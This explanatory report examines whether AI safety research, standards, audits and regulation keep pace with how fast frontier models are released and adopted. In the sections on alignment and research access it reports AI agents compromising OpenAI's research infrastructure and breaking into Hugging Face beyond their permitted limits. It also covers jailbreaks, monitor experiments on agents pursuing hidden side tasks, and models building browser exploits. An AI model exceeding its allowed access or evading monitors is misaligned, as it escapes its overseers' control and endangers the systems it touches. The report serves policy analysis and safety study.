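# Whether AI Safety Research, Auditing, Standards and Government Keep Pace with AI Deployment

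## What keeping pace means and where things stood in 2021

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) replace their systems within months, and people start using the new ones at once. The work meant to make those systems trustworthy moves more slowly. It has four parts: safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and tests whether they do; technical standards, which set out agreed requirements; independent audits, in which outsiders check a company's claims and products; and government, which makes and enforces rules. People disagree about whether these four keep pace with deployment (putting AI systems into use). Some researchers and officials think the gap is widening dangerously. Others think AI spreads through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and a few doubt that law should follow technology closely at all.

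Deployment includes internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within its own organisation, sometimes before releasing it to customers. Adoption, the spread of a released system among people and organisations, can continue for years. The dispute is sharpest over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them, but it also extends to everyday software.

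### Four functions and how they connect

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter, and someone suspects that it scores women unfairly low. Researchers first need a way to measure this, and a simple one is to compare selection rates. If the software passes on 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 18%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.6. Testers must still decide which groups to compare, how many applications to use and how low a ratio is too low. A written standard settles these points so that two testers who examine the same tool reach the same answer. If the standard sets the minimum ratio at 0.8, an auditor who obtains the vendor's records and runs the comparison will report that the tool fails. The vendor can still refuse the auditor access or ignore the finding, unless a government requires the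 audit before any employer may use the tool and fines those who disregard the result.

Each function is weak without the one before it. If researchers have no method, a standard can only require fairness in general terms. If there is no standard, a vendor can choose the auditor whose method gives the most flattering figure. If there are no competent auditors, the regulator has to take the vendor's word or do all the checking itself. This dependence is a practical problem in AI auditing. According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed the field and found that standards for evaluating AI systems were minimal at best. Auditors have since begun to converge on European and American reference texts, but those remain broad.

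Who should do which job is partly a choice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private auditors to assess frontier developers while public authorities set minimum requirements for independence and competence, supervise the auditors and punish negligent work. Financial auditing already works this way. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to examine fast-changing systems themselves, but they also expect a purely private scheme to turn into "compliance theater".

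Influence also runs backwards along the chain, as when public measurement made an academic audit of face recognition possible. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) describes the case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had developed a dataset and a method of analysis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built on both in their 2018 Gender Shades project, which showed that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its systems. In 2019 NIST published far larger tests, covering more than a hundred face recognition systems, and found significant demographic disparities.

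### Why oversight tends to come late

The difference in speed is usually called the pacing problem. Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) gave it a standard formulation, in which technologies develop at an accelerating pace while the legal means of overseeing them are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, regulations become rigid and courts take years. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight. Andrew Askland repeats one of Marchant's examples in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's volume *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade the standard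 periodically and scientific progress made the contradiction foreseeable.

David Collingridge described a dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that faster legislatures would not remove. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but that too little is then known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Unlike the pacing problem, which concerns slow institutions, this dilemma concerns information that does not exist yet, so even a quick regulator lacks it.

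Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. He thought control was still possible, and he advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer systems whose performance tolerates error, and manage entrenchment, so that they can correct a mistake after discovering it. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one with a few large units that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. AI's development fits this advice poorly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and a fault in one of them can spread to everything built on it.

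AI policymakers now face a related problem, called the evidence dilemma. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench measures that do not work. Both editions are addressed to policymakers, but anyone who writes a standard for a technology whose failures are still being discovered faces the same choice.

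Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulation should first help people identify, study and deliberate about AI risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals to that end. They warn that demands for conclusive evidence were used as a delaying tactic in the tobacco debates of around 1965 and the fossil fuel debates of around 1985. By contrast, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for artificial general intelligence, accepts precautions against severe harms even though thin evidence makes them more likely to backfire, and defers some other risks until the relevant capabilities are better understood. This deferral is safe only if safety research speeds up in parallel and researchers foresee the deferred risks in time, and these assumptions about pace could be wrong.

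Critics reject the idea that governance should keep pace with technology. The Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) traces part of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society from outside, when in fact people and institutions shape it throughout. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a government that changes its regulatory regime for every innovation risks getting governance wrong, and he borrows from finance theory the idea that waiting has a value of its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, and that legal restraint preserves the conditions in which both can evolve. These objections are strong against a new statute for each new product but much weaker against research, testing and audits, because waiting is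 worthwhile when useful information arrives in the meantime, and somebody has to collect that information.

### Late, too small, or aimed at the wrong thing

A check can fail to keep up with deployment in three separate ways, and remedies for one may do nothing for the others.

A check on an AI system can come too late. Lag is the time between the deployment of an AI capability and the first working check on it. For example, a hiring tool's vendor might retrain its model in March when the only audit dates from January. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days apart, while one federal provision, from the Countering Human Trafficking Act of 2021, took 435 days to go from proposal to enactment.

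Measuring a lag requires deciding what ends it. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a strict test for governance of AI-powered robots. The lag ends only when an institution changes a duty it can enforce, begins an official review of the market or the rules, starts a funded adjustment scheme, or gets practical help to the people affected. Speeches and early consultations don't count, so a government that announces an AI strategy within weeks may still be years behind.

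A check can also lack capacity, meaning the amount of deployment that the available people, money, computing power and access can cover. If 500 employers use screening software and the country has auditors for only 20, most of the tools go unaudited, even if each audit is prompt and accurate. Liu makes a similar point about robots, noting that a sector may respond quickly to the deployments it can see but remain far behind if only a small share are reported. Liu counts this mismatch as part of lag. Treating capacity separately makes it easier to see whether an institution needs a shorter procedure or more staff.

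The third failure is a lack of validity, which means that the check measures the wrong thing. The audit of the hiring tool could find equal selection rates for men and women but miss that the software rejects disabled applicants, or that its scores are unrelated to who does the job well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. In one study it cites, language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models. Rules can lose validity in the same way. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set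 amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to raise performance by using more computing power when the model runs.

Fixing one of these failures can also worsen another. A regulator in a hurry may adopt whatever test is available, which shortens the lag but reduces validity. Training many more auditors to apply a poor standard increases capacity but spreads the standard's errors. Brundage and colleagues raise this concern when they call for the number of audit providers to grow rapidly without a loss of quality.

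For the same reason, a rising number of laws, frameworks, audits or papers does not by itself show that a gap is closing. Deployment may be growing faster. If auditors examine 10 of 100 hiring tools one year and 20 of 400 the next, their output has doubled but their coverage has fallen from 10% to 5%. Some activity also has no practical effect. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, hundreds of laws or rules aimed at particular technological threats are proposed each year at the US federal level alone, but a proposal binds nobody until it passes. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that growth but also finds that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited. The frameworks may well be useful, but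 the number of them does not show whether they are.

### The position in 2021

In 2021 most of the institutions this report covers were only proposals or did not exist. On 21 April the European Commission proposed what it called the first-ever legal framework on AI (*Europe fit for the Digital Age*, 2021). This became the EU AI Act, whose main obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027. The United States had no common framework for managing AI risk; NIST published its voluntary one in January 2023. No government had an institute for testing advanced AI models until Britain set one up later in 2023.

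Independent checking was even less developed. Whittlestone and Clark found no accepted or standardised approach to impact assessment or assurance for AI systems, although the proposed European law would require conformity assessments, which check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Their examples of outside scrutiny, Gender Shades and the NIST tests, concerned face recognition and computer vision products. Audits of frontier developers with access to confidential information barely existed. In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, though a growing field of outside assessment offered a foundation for it.

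Because binding rules were so far off, some scholars turned to soft law, meaning codes, principles and guidelines that set expectations without direct legal force. Marchant recommended it in September 2021 in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, though he called it perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others".

Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, argued instead that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI, and that convening experts whenever a question came up was too ad hoc and slow. They contrasted this with economic policy, which relies on regular inflation figures. They proposed that governments continuously measure AI systems in three areas: harms from deployed systems, progress and attention in research, and the maturity of capabilities in fields such as medicine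 or security. They said universities and companies could do part of the work, but governments should set the objectives and keep the core data and tools themselves.

One of Whittlestone and Clark's suggestions would measure pace directly. Researchers had long tracked progress in computer vision on ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled images, and had added harder variants with deliberately difficult or stylised pictures. A government that tracked scores on both could see whether these systems' robustness was rising as fast as their basic ability. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that the scheme could fail if a government set up a measurement body whose findings never reached the people making decisions. They advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need.

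Their paper opens with the policy problems of its time: face recognition, manipulated video, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that radicalise users. They wanted governments to test deployed products using only what an ordinary customer could obtain, and they expressly ruled out privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues now regard public access as insufficient for meaningful assurance about frontier systems, so the checks people ask for have become more demanding since 2021.

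Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, companies would deploy harmful systems that officials had no tools to address. Policymakers would know less and less compared with industry, and surprises would push them into hurried, imprecise lawmaking. Private interests would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial ends. Five years later, in August 2026, *The Closing Window* still lists tracking AI capabilities among the things governments need to start doing. It calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and warns that without this information a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

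## How fast AI is released and adopted

Private groups now do some of the measuring that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, their computing power and their use. Developers release models at one rate, measured ability rises at another, and people and firms adopt the models at a third, though people who discuss the pace of AI tend to conflate these rates. Developers can also start using a model internally well before they release it. An auditor of hospital software and a government worried about hacking have to keep up with different rates.

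### How often developers release models

Release dates are public, so this speed is the easiest to measure. Each average below is the time between the first and last release in a series, divided by the number of releases after the first. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November.

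| Series | First and last release | Successors | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | 7 August 2025, 9 July 2026 | 6 | 56 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 22 May 2025, 24 July 2026 | 6 | 71 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 9 June 2026, 9 November 2026 | 2 | 77 days |
| Any developer, new record on Epoch AI's capability index | 12 September 2024, 9 June 2026 | 12 | 53 days |

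The gaps in OpenAI's series ranged from 28 to 98 days.

These averages depend on what counts as a new model. Anthropic released five intermediate versions between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5, so the average gap is 71 days if every version counts and 428 days if only whole-number generations do. Release dates can also be unclear. The US government restricted Fable 5 shortly after its release because of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and users worldwide regained access on 1 July. *AISN #76* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described limits on access to GPT-5.6 on 6 July, but Epoch AI lists the model's release date as 9 July.

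### How fast capability rises

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. To get a score, a model needs results from at least four benchmarks, out of a pool of more than three dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Models often take different tests, so Epoch AI also estimates how hard each test is. If one model took an easy test and another took a hard one, results from a third model that took both can be used to compare the tests. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

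Epoch AI estimated the trend by fitting straight lines through the models that set a record when they came out. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. The faster line is based on only 13 models and the slower one on 10.

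Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. The faster trend line projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The model was about five months ahead of the trend but at the edge of that range, so this single score is weak evidence of a new acceleration. Part of the jump may also come from changes in the scale, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

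A single score hides large differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but a lower one on software engineering (164 to 167). *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the Epoch index into four abilities and finds that models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence.

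A high score also does not prove that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

### How soon open-weight models follow

Most of the record-setting models are closed, meaning customers use them through the developer's service. The developer can watch for abuse and withdraw access, as happened with Fable 5. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies.

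Open models trailed the best closed ones by 4.4 months in September 2026, according to *Nvidia's 'run fast' splits the AI industry* (Linford, 2026). Epoch AI's data give the same figure for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index and came out 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to score at least that high. The same calculation gives 229 days for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and 153 for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

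The 4.4-month estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7, which corresponds to a gap of about seven months, to 159.7, which corresponds to just under three. Benchmark scores also leave out much of what makes a model useful. Still, a government that restricts a closed model probably has well under a year before a downloadable model scores as high on tests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which helps developers who are behind catch up.

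### How fast people and firms take AI up

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Programmers adopted it early, and by late 2025 over half of the professional developers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported using AI tools regularly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) cite that figure in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, but add that effects on the overall labour market were limited and the evidence on productivity was mixed. On realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, AI systems succeeded less than 40% of the time.

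Figures like these measure how many people use AI, or how often. They do not distinguish a student who asks for a summary from a doctor who asks for a dose, although an error matters far more in the second case. Usage records have a different weakness, since even a large sample may cover only one product. Epoch AI's ChatGPT explorer, for example, draws on metadata from 8.3 million messages, all from ChatGPT.

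The number of people using AI may also become a poor measure of how much AI is in use, because one person can direct many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Deutscher reports that Anthropic had Fable 5.2 use 1,000 agents to build an operating system in about eight days. Stewart cites Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Actual use may stay far below that.

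### Use before release

Outsiders can rarely see when a company's staff start using a new model, so public evidence gives only a minimum for how long staff use it before release. Anthropic used an unreleased model to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The work was public by 4 September 2026, two months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. But the unreleased model may not have been Fable 5.2, since Deutscher says Fable 5.2 cut the same job from 11 days to 30 hours.

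OpenAI spent weeks previewing GPT-6 Astra's mathematical results and explaining why its cybersecurity abilities needed stronger safeguards, according to the review *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. Reviewers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried the model on practical work before the launch.

A long interval before release can improve safety if testers use the time. But during that interval, the company's own staff may be working with a model that no outsider has checked. Measuring the lag from the release date therefore understates it for risks that arise inside the developer.

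### What a slow check misses

If a check takes L months to build and a developer releases a major model every R months, the developer will release L/R models before the check exists. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took four to five years to develop their AI risk management standard. Chris Meserole, head of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, considered that far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

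Take the midpoint, 54 months, and the Fable releases of 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026. Two gaps in 153 days make R about 2.5 months:

L/R = 54/2.5 ≈ 21.6

A committee that began work on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 would finish in December 2030. If releases continued at the same pace, there would be about 21 more by then. If the capability record kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 63 points, more than the 48 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Fable 5.2.

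Two gaps are too few for a reliable forecast, and the answer depends heavily on which models count as major. If R is the 428 days between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5, just under four releases pass, so the committee would still have started its work about four generations earlier. This matters more for a test designed around one model's abilities than for a standard on how a company manages risk, which can apply to models built after the committee wrote it.

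A finished check can also go out of date. If its result stays valid for V months and someone renews it every T months, it covers at most V/T of the time, up to 100%. For example, if a yearly audit of the Fable models is valid only until the next release 2.5 months later, it covers at most 2.5/12, or about 21%, of the year. The true share is lower because auditors need time to work. If they report a month after the release, their findings are current for only 1.5 months, or 12.5% of the year.

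The *International AI Safety Report* ran into this problem in its first year. It published an update months after the January 2025 edition, explaining that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Publishing more often reduces T. An auditor can also increase V by examining things that change less between versions, such as how a company decides whether a model is safe to release.

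Both formulas count from a model's release. If most of the harm comes only after hospitals, banks or courts begin to rely on the model, the count should start later, and a standard that looks late under these formulas may arrive in time.

### The case that slow adoption leaves time

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make that case in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal although both transformed society. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They present "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

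Their argument depends on separating a new method from its effects on society. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes the steps between the two. Researchers develop a capability, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use these products to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt to what has become possible.

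Different obstacles slow each step. A model that does well on tests may be too unreliable for a product, and an organisation that buys a good product may still have to retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories around electricity, which took decades. Where errors are dangerous, safety requirements slow adoption further. On this account, capability can rise as fast as Epoch AI's index suggests while its effects take decades to unfold, which gives institutions time to learn.

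According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, the argument is compatible with regulating now against harms from existing generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Medicine is often cited as evidence that AI changes professions slowly. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs many more radiologists than in 2016, according to a 2025 article in Prospect. This is good evidence of slow change in the profession, but much weaker evidence that institutions have time to prepare, because a hospital that already runs more than 250 models needs someone to check them now.

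The figures from 2026 only partly fit the theory. The top-ranked models fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees, which is the gap between capability and useful work that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But near-daily use has grown quickly, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Some of the old obstacles may also be shrinking. A system that can operate existing software through its ordinary screens needs less redesign around it than an electric motor did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the higher score is too low for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

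Individuals can also adopt AI without waiting for an organisation to restructure. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, acknowledges that AI companions and the harms of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, surprised most observers. The guide treats such surprises as typical of powerful technologies and points out that other harms that were widely predicted, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not occurred. This is a fair point about forecasting, but regulators of consumer chatbots still have little extra time, since the harm can begin as soon as people start using the chatbots.

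Critics also question the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically valid, since sudden change could follow a gradual start, but it does not show that sudden change is coming.

Some important uses of AI skip the slow steps of adoption. An AI developer can use a new model for its own coding and research without going through a hospital's approval process or a long search for customers. Stewart says OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. If this internal use speeds up development of the next model, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy will not hold that development back. But rising spending does not show how much faster the research goes, and developers still have to train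 and test what their models produce.

Attackers can skip those steps too. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 study security patches for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that it worked out the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in the systems that attackers target. Those defences can work if they arrive in time, but in the Firefox test the model built its attacks before users had received the patches.

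## Technical safety research, its size and its results

Technical safety research develops the defences that others can then install. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) defined the field as machine learning (ML) research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme events. It named four areas that were ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Because the list predates ChatGPT, it is a useful baseline for judging what researchers have achieved since.

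### What limits the research

A safety experiment needs researchers, money, computing power and a model to study. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, needed all four to study weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and in the experiment the weak model stands in for the people. Wen and colleagues score each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovers (PGR):

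PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is the strong model's score after training by the weak teacher. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 70%, the method has recovered half the gap between W and C, so its PGR is 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

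Wen and colleagues, who did part of their work through an Anthropic fellowship, say that the bottleneck is people. They have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and time spent on well-defined problems leaves less for vaguer ones that depend more on human judgement. Computing power was not the obstacle, because the team chose two open-weight models so small that each training run took less than two hours, which many university groups could afford.

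Inside an AI company, managers can also move computing power to safety quickly if they choose to. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the computing power that went to reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra-class models until 6 August served to test safety and security improvements. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

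Researchers outside the companies have a different problem, lack of access. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry. Developers no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model to find out what caused a behaviour, although they can examine the internals of open-weight models.

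Funding is the hardest input to measure. From 2019 to 2026, 120 safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences credited the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, while 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. Philanthropic support therefore depends heavily on one donor. But acknowledgements omit grant sizes, as well as the salaries and computing power that AI companies pay for themselves.

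### How much research there is

Counts of safety research differ mainly because they define safety differently.

| What is counted | What qualifies as safety | Growth | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language articles (ETO) | Almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | Up 312% from 2018 to 2023 | About 2% |
| Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Frontier AI safety and misalignment; fairness, truthfulness and general reliability are separate | 31 in 2021, 744 in 2025 | 0.7% in 2021, 6.1% in 2025 |
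| Full-time technical safety researchers | Work in the dedicated AI safety field | About 300 in 2022, about 600 in 2025 | No comparable figure |

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. A machine learning model identified the articles, and ETO warns that the model sometimes includes ones that don't belong.

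Counts of safety research depend heavily on how it is defined. In ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, the top ten companies by number of safety articles include the German engineering group Robert Bosch, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The narrower conference count includes 74 papers by OpenAI researchers and 51 by Anthropic researchers. A government would learn little from the broad count about how many people study the risks of frontier models. The broad count is more useful for comparing countries. American output grew by 66% over those years and Chinese output by 365%, though American institutions still produced the most articles.

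For the conference count, a language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract. By this count, the number of safety papers rose 24-fold between 2021 and 2025, while the total number of accepted papers rose 2.6-fold. At the two of the three conferences held so far in 2026, 8.3% of accepted papers were on safety.

The number of dedicated researchers grew far more slowly than the number of papers, which suggests that most of the new work comes from other researchers. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. More people now contribute, but some of the growth may come from researchers who now label their work as safety when they would once have called it something else. The count also leaves out blog posts and preprints, where much safety work first appears, such as the work Wen and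 colleagues published on an Anthropic blog.

None of these figures compares safety research with companies' unpublished capability research, so safety's share of all AI work could still be falling.

### The four problems of 2021

Attention to the four areas has been uneven. Across all years, the conference count includes 457 papers on alignment training and 298 on robustness to attacks, but only 53 on monitoring. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest group with 657 papers, and it can help with both monitoring and alignment. Newer risks have also changed research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting that May, updates the previous year's list to account for increasingly capable autonomous agents and growing misuse.

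Robustness means withstanding hazards such as unusual inputs and deliberate attacks. For chatbots, a common test is whether a jailbreak works. OpenAI tried two sets of jailbreaks on its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini and on the older o1, and measured how often each model avoided unsafe answers. On human-written jailbreaks, o3 scored 100%, o4-mini 99% and o1 97%. On StrongReject, a published benchmark, o3 and o1 scored 97% and o4-mini 96%.

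These are high scores, but an attacker can try more than once. If a model fails 3% of the time and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

which passes 50% at the 23rd attempt. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse every version of a request, or an attacker may learn from each refusal. Still, an average score on known jailbreaks reveals little about the next one. More than a year after o3, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a jailbreak.

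In Hendrycks's list, alignment means steering ML systems. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) distinguishes a model's willingness to pursue the goal it receives from its ability to hold to general principles in unfamiliar situations. He describes two main ways of training for alignment. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written set of rules, which works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. Or they can build on the good conduct a model picks up from its early training data, but later training on very hard goals can teach it to bend its principles. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits on what they were supposed to do.

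Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure. Wen and colleagues measured progress on a narrower problem, weak-to-strong supervision. They gave it to nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks that the agents had not used to develop it. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. This is real progress on one well-defined part of alignment, but the experiment did not test whether a model will keep its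 principles in a situation that nobody anticipated.

Systemic safety, the reduction of hazards in the world where AI is used, includes using machine learning to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing. Defenders' main difficulty has shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that a known flaw is still dangerous until it is fixed, so the count of discoveries overstates the gain in security. The ability to find vulnerabilities also helps attackers.

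Monitoring, the work of identifying hazards, has become harder as AI systems do more on their own. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes experiments in which one model reviewed an agent's actions to detect whether the agent was pursuing a second task besides its assigned one. Detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. This is a serious problem for any developer whose newest model is stronger than anything available to monitor it.

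A more routine kind of monitoring already works in part. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is valuable because the checks in use at the time had missed those bugs.

### From research to product

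One monitoring method moved from a first result to a released product in about 15 months. A person or another model reads a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of trouble. If developers reward only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of those steps.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI saw the first results that gave it confidence in this kind of training in mid-2023, and realized at the same time that it could monitor the written reasoning. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it, but also to make it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. OpenAI has since tried not to supervise the reasoning, and monitors it to study how its models behave in situations their training did not cover.

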